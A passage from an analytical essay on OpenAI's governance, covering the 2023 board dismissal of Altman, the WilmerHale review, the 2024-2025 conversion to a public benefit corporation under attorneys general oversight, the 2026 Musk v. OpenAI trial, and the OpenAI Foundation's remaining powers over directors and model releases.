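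The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo is weaker than it first looks. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what OpenAI's lawyer Jason Kwon thought of the model's safety review. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the panel, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had believed what Murati told him and had not asked Kwon. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as a paid expert for Musk. He assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove the facts, and said that no board could accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and lied about it, even if the model turned out to be safe.

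Candour and safety are also more closely connected than most accounts of the dismissal suggest. The outside directors had no staff of their own, so if they could not believe what the chief executive told them about a safety review, they could not oversee safety, whether or not any particular model was dangerous. Toner complained that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products.

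The theory that the board acted because OpenAI was commercialising too fast has less support. In September 2022 Murati had written Altman a list of complaints, including that he wanted $100 million in revenue and didn't mind how the company got it. But she testified that her concerns were "completely management related". McCauley doubted that the nonprofit was really overseeing the business, and thought the stakes were about to rise. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board until 2023, was uneasy about a proposal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had financial interests. However, both men had disclosed those interests and did not vote. These were worries about who controlled the company's commercial decisions rather than objections to growth.

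Personal conflict played a part. According to the memo, Altman once told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would run. Sutskever regarded this as lying, though a more sympathetic colleague might have called it avoiding an argument. During the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to the former OpenAI director Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. That connection would have mattered a great deal if the merger had gone ahead, but it does not explain why D'Angelo or Sutskever, who opposed the merger, wanted Altman gone.

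According to the best-supported account, three outside directors had stopped trusting what the chief executive told them, two of his most senior colleagues had privately told them they were right, and several departures from the board had left just enough votes to dismiss him. Sutskever said the process that followed was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters".

### The WilmerHale review

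On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired WilmerHale to review what had happened. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024 and announced the same day that Altman would rejoin the board and that Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo would join as new members.

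WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the directors believed removing Altman would ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. They acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

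Both sides could claim support from these findings, partly because the last two concern different questions. A board can replace a chief executive because it has lost confidence in him, even if it was not obliged to dismiss him, and WilmerHale accepted that this board had lost confidence in Altman. The firm also found that the November statement "accurately recounted" the directors' decision and reasons. This confirms that they sincerely thought Altman had not been candid with them, but not that they were correct. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith.

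OpenAI did not publish the report itself (OODAloop, 2024). The summary does not describe the incidents that worried the directors, and it includes no finding on whether Altman had misled them about any particular one. It does not include the lawyers' view of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, for example. OpenAI has also not explained how the lawyers separated a loss of trust from concerns about safety, even though Toner and McCauley have both testified that the information they could not trust included information about safety.

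The special committee that commissioned the investigation consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever had no reason to doubt their independence, though he said he was too far removed to judge the investigation. A finding that Altman had to leave would have reopened the crisis they had joined to end. This is a good reason to want the underlying report, although it doesn't make their conclusion wrong.

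The new board also adopted governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a committee on mission and strategy. The hotline may be the most useful of these, because in 2023 the directors had to rely on two executives with grievances, one of whom would not speak openly. Toner still thought the Deployment Safety Board was fragile when she gave her deposition.

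### Why the vote did not hold

After the vote, the board had four members. When Sutskever changed sides, the three outside directors still had a majority and could legally have stood by the decision, but they settled.

McCauley testified that the structure only worked if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed. The four directors suspected Altman of misleading them and could hardly ask him for proof, so they worked in secret with two of his subordinates. They then could not interview the other people named in the memo, consult Microsoft or find out how the staff would react without the risk that Altman would hear of it. Sutskever, who worked alongside the staff, had not expected them to feel strongly either way. WilmerHale's criticisms of the process are fair, but a more open process would have given Altman time to win over one of the four, whose vote, with his own and Brockman's, would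 have been enough to block the dismissal. The directors therefore seem to have been unable to prepare better without a serious risk that the dismissal would fail.

Secrecy also left the directors without an explanation they could give publicly. Most of the screenshots came from Murati, whom they had just put in charge, so publishing the screenshots would have exposed her as a source. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had mattered. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Murati had told the staff on Friday what she had told the directors, the board would have had a witness whom employees knew and respected. Instead, employees heard a detailed story from Altman's side and one vague sentence from the board. Nadella called the dismissal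 "amateur city" and said he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

The employees' anger would probably not have forced the directors out without Microsoft's offer to hire all of them. A researcher who resigns in protest normally gives up a salary, has to find another job, and cannot be sure that anyone else will follow. The offer removed most of that risk, so employees could sign the letter with little to lose, and each signature made the next one safer.

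Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff was credible because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off. Microsoft had also obtained greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property under the 2023 investment agreement. If it had hired the staff as well, it could have continued much of OpenAI's work under its own name, leaving the nonprofit's directors in control of a company with almost no employees.

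None of the testimony suggests that Microsoft threatened to switch off any computers, and it didn't need to. It also had its own reason to want the crisis to end quickly, since its share price had fallen on the news. On Monday morning Murati wrote to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". He asked, "For real this time?", and she replied that it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed.

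### Did employees' shares decide the outcome?

The staff also had money at stake, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, centres its explanation on this. It takes the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the way listed companies gradually give up their social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers a high price for a clean company, planning to run it in a dirtier, more profitable way. Each small stockholder knows that one vote will hardly affect the result, does not feel responsible for the pollution, and sells. Directors who want to keep control expect this and choose the dirty strategy themselves.

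Nobody could make such a bid for OpenAI, because investors could not buy control of the nonprofit. The chapter argues that the pressure came instead from "superstakeholders", people or companies that the business cannot do without and that also own a share of its future profits. OpenAI's researchers could leave and Microsoft could withhold its computers, whereas an ordinary stockholder can only sell or complain. On this view, OpenAI protected its mission from investors but gave the same financial incentive to people and companies with far more power to act on it.

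The share sale under way in November 2023 is the best evidence for this. OpenAI's employees had had few chances to sell their equity. In the sale, which closed in February 2024, the investment firm Thrive Capital bought their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. (The chapter calls this a rise of nearly 300%, but it is about 176%.) When the board dismissed Altman, outside investors started to pull out of such purchases and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. An employee about to sell $1 million of stock therefore had a financial reason to want Altman back quickly.

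It is harder to show that financial interest was decisive. If more than 750 of about 770 employees signed the letter, about 97% did, including recent recruits with little equity and safety researchers who distrusted the company's commercial direction. Campbell testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Sutskever owned equity both when he voted to dismiss Altman and when he changed his mind. He testified that he had not been worried about losing it, although his lawyer would not let him say how much it was worth, and its value has since risen. He said he signed because he did not want OpenAI to be destroyed.

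The chapter argues that employees who receive only a salary prefer a stable company, while those with equity prefer a riskier and more profitable one. By that reasoning, salaried employees would also have had good reason to sign the letter, because reinstating Altman was the quickest way to restore stability in November 2023. The signatures are therefore consistent with either motive. The board also was not asking anyone to choose between profit and the mission. It had not proposed to delay a product or turn down a contract, and WilmerHale found that neither commercial pace nor safety had caused the dismissal.

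The chapter says it can "only speculate" about what the board misjudged. Its account of leverage holds up well, because indispensable staff and an indispensable supplier did together defeat a board with full legal authority. The claim that equity pulled those people, and through them the company, toward profit needs different evidence, such as whether employees with more stock signed earlier, or how the staff of a comparable laboratory without stock would behave. Later events at OpenAI fit the theory loosely. By the end of 2024 the company had disbanded both of its long-term safety teams, and Campbell left because she saw nowhere else there to do that work. But competition with other developers could have produced the same result without the influence of employees' shares.

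If this explanation is right, the problem is hard to fix. The chapter discusses giving staff more shares when the company meets safety targets. But somebody has to measure safety, and a board that has drifted from the mission could measure it generously. Such shares also usually pay out after three years, while some of the harm might take decades to appear. Alternatively, the company could pay staff in cash, borrowed through bonds that penalise it for abandoning its mission. It would need lenders willing to accept a poor return for the sake of that mission, and few such lenders have billions of dollars.

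### The case for the staff

Many people who took part believe instead that the employees and Microsoft stopped four inexperienced directors from wrecking an important organisation because of second-hand complaints. The directors had not heard Altman's side, checked the memo with the colleagues it named, or secured the support of the successor they announced. Within two days they had replaced her and at least discussed handing the company to a competitor. Fried and Reiter treat the case as a warning about what guardians who answer to nobody can do. If no one has a legal right to vote against such a board, employees' threats to resign are one of the few remaining checks on it.

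The staff also had a serious argument based on the mission. A nonprofit that wants to influence how AI develops needs people who can build it. If those people had moved to Microsoft, the same research would have continued under directors with no duty to put humanity first. Campbell's reasons for signing show that an employee could support Altman's return without trusting him much or caring about the stock price.

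This argument is persuasive as a criticism of how the board acted, but less persuasive as a defence of the letter as a check on bad decisions. Most of the signatories knew even less about the evidence than the directors did. They could not have told a well-founded dismissal from a reckless one, and their threat would have been equally powerful against either. By threatening to go to Microsoft, they also exposed the mission to the outcome Campbell feared. A better board might have kept more of them on its side by explaining the dismissal publicly, finding a committed successor and calling Nadella beforehand. But it would still have needed Microsoft's computers, and the employees would still have been about to sell their shares.

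In May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* that they had joined the board hoping its structure could be a model for others, but now believed that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments had to regulate the industry. Their argument only requires that such boards be unreliable. A board that loses control of its company within five days of using its main power is hard to call reliable, even if Toner and McCauley were generalising from a single failure in which they had made serious mistakes, and even if the profit motive is easier to find in the reaction to their decision than in its causes. A regulator with the power to demand documents would not have had to wait for two executives to come forward, and Microsoft could not have escaped the regulator's decision by hiring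 OpenAI's staff. The regulator would still have had to learn most of what it knew about the models from the people who built them.

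## The contest over OpenAI's conversion, 2024 to 2026

The new directors of the OpenAI nonprofit had the same legal authority over the company that their predecessors had used unsuccessfully. In December 2024 they published a plan for the nonprofit to give up that authority.

### Why the structure got in the way of raising money

The main reason for the conversion was the price of computers. When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, it expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. By the end of 2024, large companies were putting hundreds of billions into AI, and OpenAI (2024) wrote that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It could offer them only a capped share of profits. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, that many potential investors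 had turned down recent funding rounds for this reason. They also cited competitors' 2025 budgets, including up to $65 billion at Meta and $75 billion at Google.

Altman gave a different reason for dropping the profit caps in a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published. He wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. This is an odd argument for removing a high cap, which costs investors little if competition keeps profits too modest to reach it. The argument works better for low caps, such as the limit of six times its investment that Microsoft accepted in 2021.

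OpenAI also complained that its structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". That was true, but OpenAI had designed the structure in 2019 to put those interests second.

Investors then set deadlines for the change. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion by selling convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares if the company meets certain conditions. According to heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co*, the notes would become a little over 4% of the company. If OpenAI did not meet the conditions within two years, the investors could ask for their money back or try to negotiate a larger stake. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* gives the interest rate as 9%, so OpenAI would have owed about $7.8 billion in October 2026. OpenAI was losing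 money and could not easily have repaid that.

The Japanese investment group SoftBank set a tighter deadline. On 31 March 2025 it agreed to invest up to $40 billion, partly on behalf of co-investors, with $10 billion due in April and the rest in December. Under the terms in SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the December payment would fall from as much as $30 billion to $10 billion if OpenAI had not recapitalised by the end of the year or, in some circumstances, early 2026. Ghaffary (2025) reported in *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value* that OpenAI could look for other investors to fill the gap. The gap could be as large as $20 billion, more than Microsoft had invested in its three deals between 2019 and 2023.

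These investors could not vote on the nonprofit's directors, but they could make it expensive for the directors to keep the structure. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft had put similar pressure on the old board in November 2023, but they had improvised it over a few days, whereas the new investors wrote their conditions into contracts. The nonprofit controlled the company that signed those contracts, so its directors were partly responsible for the pressure they later cited.

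SoftBank's published condition was also narrower than the plan OpenAI was pursuing. It called for "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall", meaning a change to the order in which holders receive the company's profits, and did not mention who appointed the directors. OpenAI could therefore satisfy SoftBank by replacing capped profit shares with ordinary stock, even if the nonprofit kept control. Press reports of the condition on the 2024 notes are vaguer. The Peak described it as becoming a for-profit enterprise, so investors in those notes may have expected the nonprofit to give up control.

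### The December 2024 plan

OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares and with OpenAI's mission as its stated public benefit. The nonprofit would exchange its rights to future profits for some of those shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire its own leadership and staff and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

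The nonprofit would have been much richer but much less powerful. Like any other minority stockholder, it would have had only the votes attached to its shares, and the company's directors would no longer have had to put the mission first. According to Fortune (2024), the limits on investors' returns would probably change too, as would the exception that kept AGI out of OpenAI's commercial licences.

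Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded nonprofit would give the PBC too much freedom to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He wanted the original mission to keep influencing product decisions such as prices and safety measures, which a separate charity for health and education could not do.

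### The legal case against it

The plan's opponents could not vote on it and most could not sue, so they wrote to the two officials who could sue. One of them, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority over OpenAI, a Delaware corporation, because California's charity law covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in the state.

On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta. They argued that the OpenAI nonprofit held all its assets in charitable trust, that it had improperly let employees and investors benefit from them, and that it was violating the terms of its tax exemption. They asked him to block the restructuring, have the assets properly valued, and give them to charities fully independent of OpenAI. They cited as precedent nonprofit health providers that had become businesses in the 1990s.

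OpenAI replied that those cases depended on a California statute about health facilities. It said an independent valuation had established that the nonprofit received a fair price for what it transferred in 2019. It also said that other charities, such as the Mozilla Foundation, control businesses that work with for-profit partners. The Mozilla comparison is a reasonable answer to the point about taxes, but Mozilla has no outside investors pressing it to change who is in charge.

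Two days after the petition, a group of former employees asked the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief supporting him. They called nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard" and said it had been critical to attracting and keeping talented people at OpenAI. OpenAI was then arguing that its structure made recruitment harder. Both claims could be true, because people who joined a charity in 2018 may have wanted something different from people weighing an offer from Meta in 2025.

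Later in April, Not for Private Gain (2025) set out the fullest version of the legal argument in an open letter to both attorneys general. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, the economists behind the theory of amoral drift. The nonprofit's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the signatories argued that building AGI is only one way to pursue it. Under *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision, those who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and no legal power to take actions that pose a "palpable and identifiable threat" to it. The signatories argued that giving up control of a leading AGI developer was such a threat. They could quote Altman, who had told a Senate committee in May 2023 that nonprofit control was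 among the safeguards that kept OpenAI focused on its mission.

On this reasoning, no price would have been high enough. The signatories asked readers to imagine a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes. They also anticipated the reply that OpenAI had to stay competitive to serve its mission. That reply holds only if humanity is better off when OpenAI builds AGI than when a competitor does. The signatories thought the best reason to believe this was the nonprofit's duty to put humanity first, and the plan would have removed that duty from the company building AGI.

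The argument about purpose is hard to answer, but the signatories said less about whether the nonprofit's control worked in practice. The board's one serious attempt to use that control, against Altman, had failed. Rose Chan Loui, who directs the nonprofit programme at UCLA's law school, told Transformer that the nonprofit might already have lost control, and that perhaps it should "take the money and run". But a later board might succeed in using its right to control the company, and as long as the nonprofit kept that right, the attorneys general could insist that its directors exercise it properly.

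### What control was worth

If the nonprofit sold, it had to receive full market value for what it gave up, but nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly what it owned. Valuation experts could not tell Transformer whether that value was closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. Chan Loui saw that the nonprofit had reported having no "controlled entities" in a tax filing, and inferred that it was probably entitled to no more than half of the company's future profits. Half of the $157 billion valuation is $78.5 billion, but the press reported that OpenAI planned to give the nonprofit shares worth about $37.5 billion.

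Those figures cover the nonprofit's claim on profits. Its right to run the company was a separate asset. If investors would pay $157 billion for a company whose board may ignore their interests, and $200 billion for the same company with an ordinary board, the extra $43 billion would come entirely from the nonprofit giving up control. Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz believed the law entitled the nonprofit to payment for that control. Karen Blackistone, a lawyer at an investment firm, saw no legal obligation to pay for it separately. It was also unclear who would argue the nonprofit's side, because the directors were widely thought to be friendly to Altman.

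In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. His lawyers said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a pretext for disrupting its fundraising, and they may well have been right. Musk was suing OpenAI and ran a competing developer, xAI, so he might have been willing to pay extra to take over a rival, or might never have expected to pay.

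The bid was awkward for the directors anyway. If they had given up control for $30 billion or $40 billion of stock, both attorneys general would have wanted to know why they had refused more than twice as much in cash or its equivalent. In their petition, the charities asked for a valuation that took the bid into account. But dollar amounts are hard to compare without knowing the value of the whole company, which was rising quickly. The table compares the bid with the stakes the press reported and the stake the nonprofit eventually received, using figures collected by Transformer and Not for Private Gain.

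| | Amount | Share of OpenAI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Stake reported in late 2024 | $37.5 billion | 24% at the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion |
| Stake reported in January 2025 | $30 billion | 19% at $157 billion, or 9% at the $340 billion then under discussion |
| Musk's bid, February 2025 | $97.4 billion | 62% at $157 billion, or 29% at $340 billion |
| Stake received in October 2025 | $130 billion | 26% |

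At the higher valuation, Musk's offer was worth about the same fraction of OpenAI as the nonprofit ended up with, and the nonprofit got its stake without selling control. This suggests that the figures reported before the bid were low. It doesn't prove that the bid increased what the nonprofit received, because the attorneys general were pressing for fair treatment at the same time and nobody has published the negotiations over the stake.

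OpenAI later avoided having to value control of the company by letting the nonprofit keep the right to choose the directors. In its May 2025 letter, it told Bonta that the bid was irrelevant because control was no longer changing hands. The nonprofit's claim on profits still had to be valued, since the caps on investors' returns were going to be removed.

### The reversal and the bargain

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC and drop its profit caps, but only the nonprofit could appoint the PBC's directors, and a sale or a change to the mission would need its consent. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the directors had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice described the same events as "engagement and prompting" by its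 attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and by Bonta. Neither side has said whether the officials threatened to sue.

Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its core work, and listed the claim among the petitioners' misconceptions. The petitioners had made that claim in April, when OpenAI's published plan was for the PBC to run and control the business.

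The open letter's organisers only partly welcomed the change. They argued in Tech Policy Press that the mission would still play "a much weaker role" than before. The nonprofit would stop managing the business and instead choose directors who would also have to weigh investors' interests.

Jennings and Bonta kept negotiating with OpenAI for almost six more months. Jennings wanted the safety mission to take priority over stockholders' financial interests, and she wanted the nonprofit to keep control and be treated fairly in both money and access to OpenAI's technology. The investors' deadline probably helped her, because OpenAI had to recapitalise by about the end of the year to be sure of SoftBank's full payment, and a lawsuit by either state could have taken far longer. The contracts that had pushed the directors toward giving up the nonprofit's control also made it financially risky for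 OpenAI to argue with officials who wanted to preserve it.

OpenAI gave formal notice of the final transaction in mid-October 2025, signed an agreement with California on 27 October, and received Delaware's non-objection the next day. In return, it accepted many conditions, including a nonprofit committee that can halt the release of a model on safety grounds. The Not for Private Gain campaign counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) and called the result "a substantial improvement" on the December plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission.

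Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was less impressed. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. He did not mention that the nonprofit's directors tried to do so in November 2023, although the outcome hardly weakens his point.

Bonta's non-objection depended on OpenAI having supplied accurate and complete information, and the agreement reserved all of his department's rights (California Department of Justice, 2025). The two sides also agreed that the document would not affect any other litigation. The charity's beneficiaries are all of humanity, but Californians elect the attorney general, and some of the agreement concerns the state and has little to do with AGI. Six of the introductory clauses concern OpenAI's economic importance to California or its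 commitment to the state, and the first numbered promise is to keep the headquarters there.

SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). The campaigners had complained in April that OpenAI never explained why a simpler capital structure required the nonprofit to lose control, and SoftBank's investment, at least, did not require it to.

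### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk had meanwhile been trying to enforce the mission himself by suing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court. He filed the suit in August 2024, two months before Jennings opened her review, later added Microsoft as a defendant, and continued after the attorneys general made their agreements. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported his lawyer Marc Toberoff as saying that they "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal". "Hastily" was an exaggeration, since Jennings had spent a year on her review.

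A private person usually needs a legal interest of their own, called standing, to sue over a charity's purpose. Musk asked California for relator status, which would have let him sue in the state's name, but Bonta's office refused in April 2025. He therefore had to rely on his own donations. He argued that the $38 million he gave had created a charitable trust, so OpenAI had to use the money for the purpose he gave it for, and that Altman and Brockman had breached that trust and enriched themselves. OpenAI disputed that his donations, some of which were indirect, had created a trust.

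The dispute about OpenAI's duty to all of humanity therefore depended heavily on what a few men had told one another years earlier. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk not to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says*, 2026). Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, 2026). That left the jury to consider claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach.

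Musk sought remedies that went much further than anything the attorneys general obtained. He asked the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and order a payment of $150 billion to a charitable trust, not to him (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Two weeks before the trial, he added a demand for Altman's resignation (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead*). An expert witness for Musk traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he gave.

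The trial lasted three weeks in Oakland in April and May 2026. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that "you can't steal a charity" and compared OpenAI's business to a museum gift shop that had taken over the museum and was selling the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the nonprofit still existed and pursued its mission. They said Musk had left after failing to get control, and had sued only once OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor.

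They also argued that he had sued too late. The law gave him three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, so he had to show that the breach happened, or that he could first have known about it, in August 2021 or later. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cut-off dates of August 2022 and November 2021 for the other two claims. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations ended in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit company in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 on terms that he said removed the profit caps.

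Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to decide before the trial whether Musk had sued too late, because the answer depended on disputed facts. On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had. As the verdict form instructed, they then answered no further questions. They gave no reasons, but the evidence against Musk included a public statement he wrote in September 2020, eleven months before the cut-off for his main claim, that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

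The jury was only advisory because Musk sought the kinds of remedy that a judge grants. Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding as the court's own the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". She was already hearing Musk's expert testify on remedies, without the jury, when the verdict was announced.

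The jurors considered when Musk knew or should have known enough to sue and, as the Daily Journal reported, never got past that first question. The court therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether anyone had breached it, whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly, or whether Microsoft had helped them. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, told reporters that the verdict was "not a technical decision, it's a substantive one". He was right that the jurors had made a finding about Musk's conduct, but he also said they had found OpenAI to be a mission-driven nonprofit, which they had not.

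Musk promised to appeal, but by mid-August 2026 he had not been able to, because his lawsuit also included antitrust and other claims that the May trial did not cover, and a losing party normally has to wait for the whole case to finish. On 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a separate final judgment on the charity claims so that he could appeal at once. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the case, reports that she had not yet ruled on the request and that he had filed no notice of appeal. An appeal that xAI filed around that time is in a separate trade-secrets case. If Musk reaches the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California, he will be challenging a finding of fact, which appeal courts rarely overturn.

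The rest of the case had little to do with the mission. Musk and xAI said that OpenAI and Microsoft restrict competition, for example by asking OpenAI's investors not to fund its competitors. OpenAI's counterclaims accused Musk of harassment. On 1 July the judge appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to try to settle the whole dispute, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. A settlement could leave the questions about the charity permanently undecided.

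### Who can enforce a charity's mission

The attorneys general got much more than Musk did, largely because they acted before the transaction closed. OpenAI wanted their non-objection and was running out of time, so they could ask for changes to the new company's founding documents without proving that anyone had broken the law. Musk was asking a judge to undo years of transactions involving hundreds of billions of dollars and many people who had done nothing wrong. Even if he had proved a breach, a judge might have hesitated to go that far.

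It is especially difficult for a donor to sue a charity that changes gradually. If a donor had sued in 2019, when the OpenAI nonprofit moved its staff and technology into a company it controlled, OpenAI would have answered that the mission was safe because the nonprofit was in charge. When Musk sued in 2024, OpenAI argued that he should have objected years before, and won. There may have been a good time to sue between those dates, but a donor would have had to recognise it without seeing the contracts. Gonzalez Rogers allowed Musk to take his claim to trial, so the case does not rule out standing for donors. But few donors could have paid for such a case, and Musk's interest in a competing company gave OpenAI an easy way to attack his motives.

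Former employees and the charities could not force OpenAI to do anything, but they could explain the problem to officials who could, and the former employees knew the company from the inside. These efforts probably mattered, since OpenAI cited civic leaders as well as the attorneys general when it reversed its plan, though it is impossible to say how much. The open letter's signatories wanted people with a special interest in the mission to be able to enforce the duty to it, alongside directors and attorneys general. They did not get that, so members of the public still have to persuade an official to act.

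That leaves a lot to the judgement of two elected officials. Before the reviews ended, Horwitz had warned that with sums like $150 billion at stake "the law has a way of getting weak". She was too pessimistic about whether the officials would intervene, but they settled for less than the critics wanted, allowing OpenAI to remove the profit caps and end the nonprofit's exclusive right to govern AGI. Bonta's office also said it was relying solely on what OpenAI had told it, which puts it in much the same position as the outside directors who depended on Altman for information in 2023.

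Musk's lawsuit failed to enforce OpenAI's mission, but it revealed a great deal about what had happened, making public Microsoft's profit caps, Brockman's private notes and the sworn testimony of the directors who dismissed Altman. California's investigation, by contrast, ended in a six-page agreement.

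## What the OpenAI Foundation can do since October 2025

The agreement with California and a similar statement from Delaware set the terms on which the OpenAI nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group. The most important terms also appear in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, which Delaware approved on 28 October 2025, according to the incorporation agent Harvard Business Services in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. Until then, the nonprofit had managed the business through a company it owned. Now it chooses the people who manage it, can veto a short list of changes, and has a committee that can stop a model's release on safety grounds.

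### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation's power comes from its Class N stock. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and the power to remove them. Neither power depends on how much of the company the Foundation owns, so it could sell most of its ordinary shares and still appoint every director. Other shareholders own 74% of the stock, which Fortune (2026) mistakenly described as the Foundation having "ceded 74% control".

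Other stockholders have a narrower power to remove directors. Not for Private Gain, citing the certificate, reported in November 2025 that this takes a two-thirds vote of the stockholders and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the stock, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, about 90% of the other votes would have to support it, including Microsoft's. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

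OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated public benefit or its governance guidelines, sell the company or its material assets, issue more Class N stock, create other stock that votes on directors (with an exception for some shares used in acquisitions), or amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder. These vetoes don't cover products, prices, budgets or most commercial contracts, so if the Foundation dislikes how OpenAI Group makes money, it has to persuade the directors or replace them.

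The bylaws that OpenAI Group adopted in October 2025 made it harder to dismiss the chief executive. Dismissal now requires the votes of two-thirds of the directors who aren't employees, according to an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). In 2023, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Altman is the only employee among OpenAI Group's nine directors, so six of the other eight would have to agree to dismiss him.

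If OpenAI Group directors refused to dismiss Altman, the Foundation could replace them, and the new directors could then vote to dismiss him. Replacing them would take the votes of six of the Foundation's eleven directors, if its board still decides by simple majority. But Altman would learn of the plan when the Foundation replaced the directors, before the vote to dismiss him. The directors who dismissed him in 2023 feared that he would get this kind of warning.

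The Foundation can also give up its control. The California agreement lets its board decide whether to give up the Class N stock, and the Foundation has its appointment and approval rights only while it holds that stock. The directors would still owe their duties to the charity's mission, so the attorneys general could go to court if the board gave up the stock for a bad reason.

### When directors may consider only the mission

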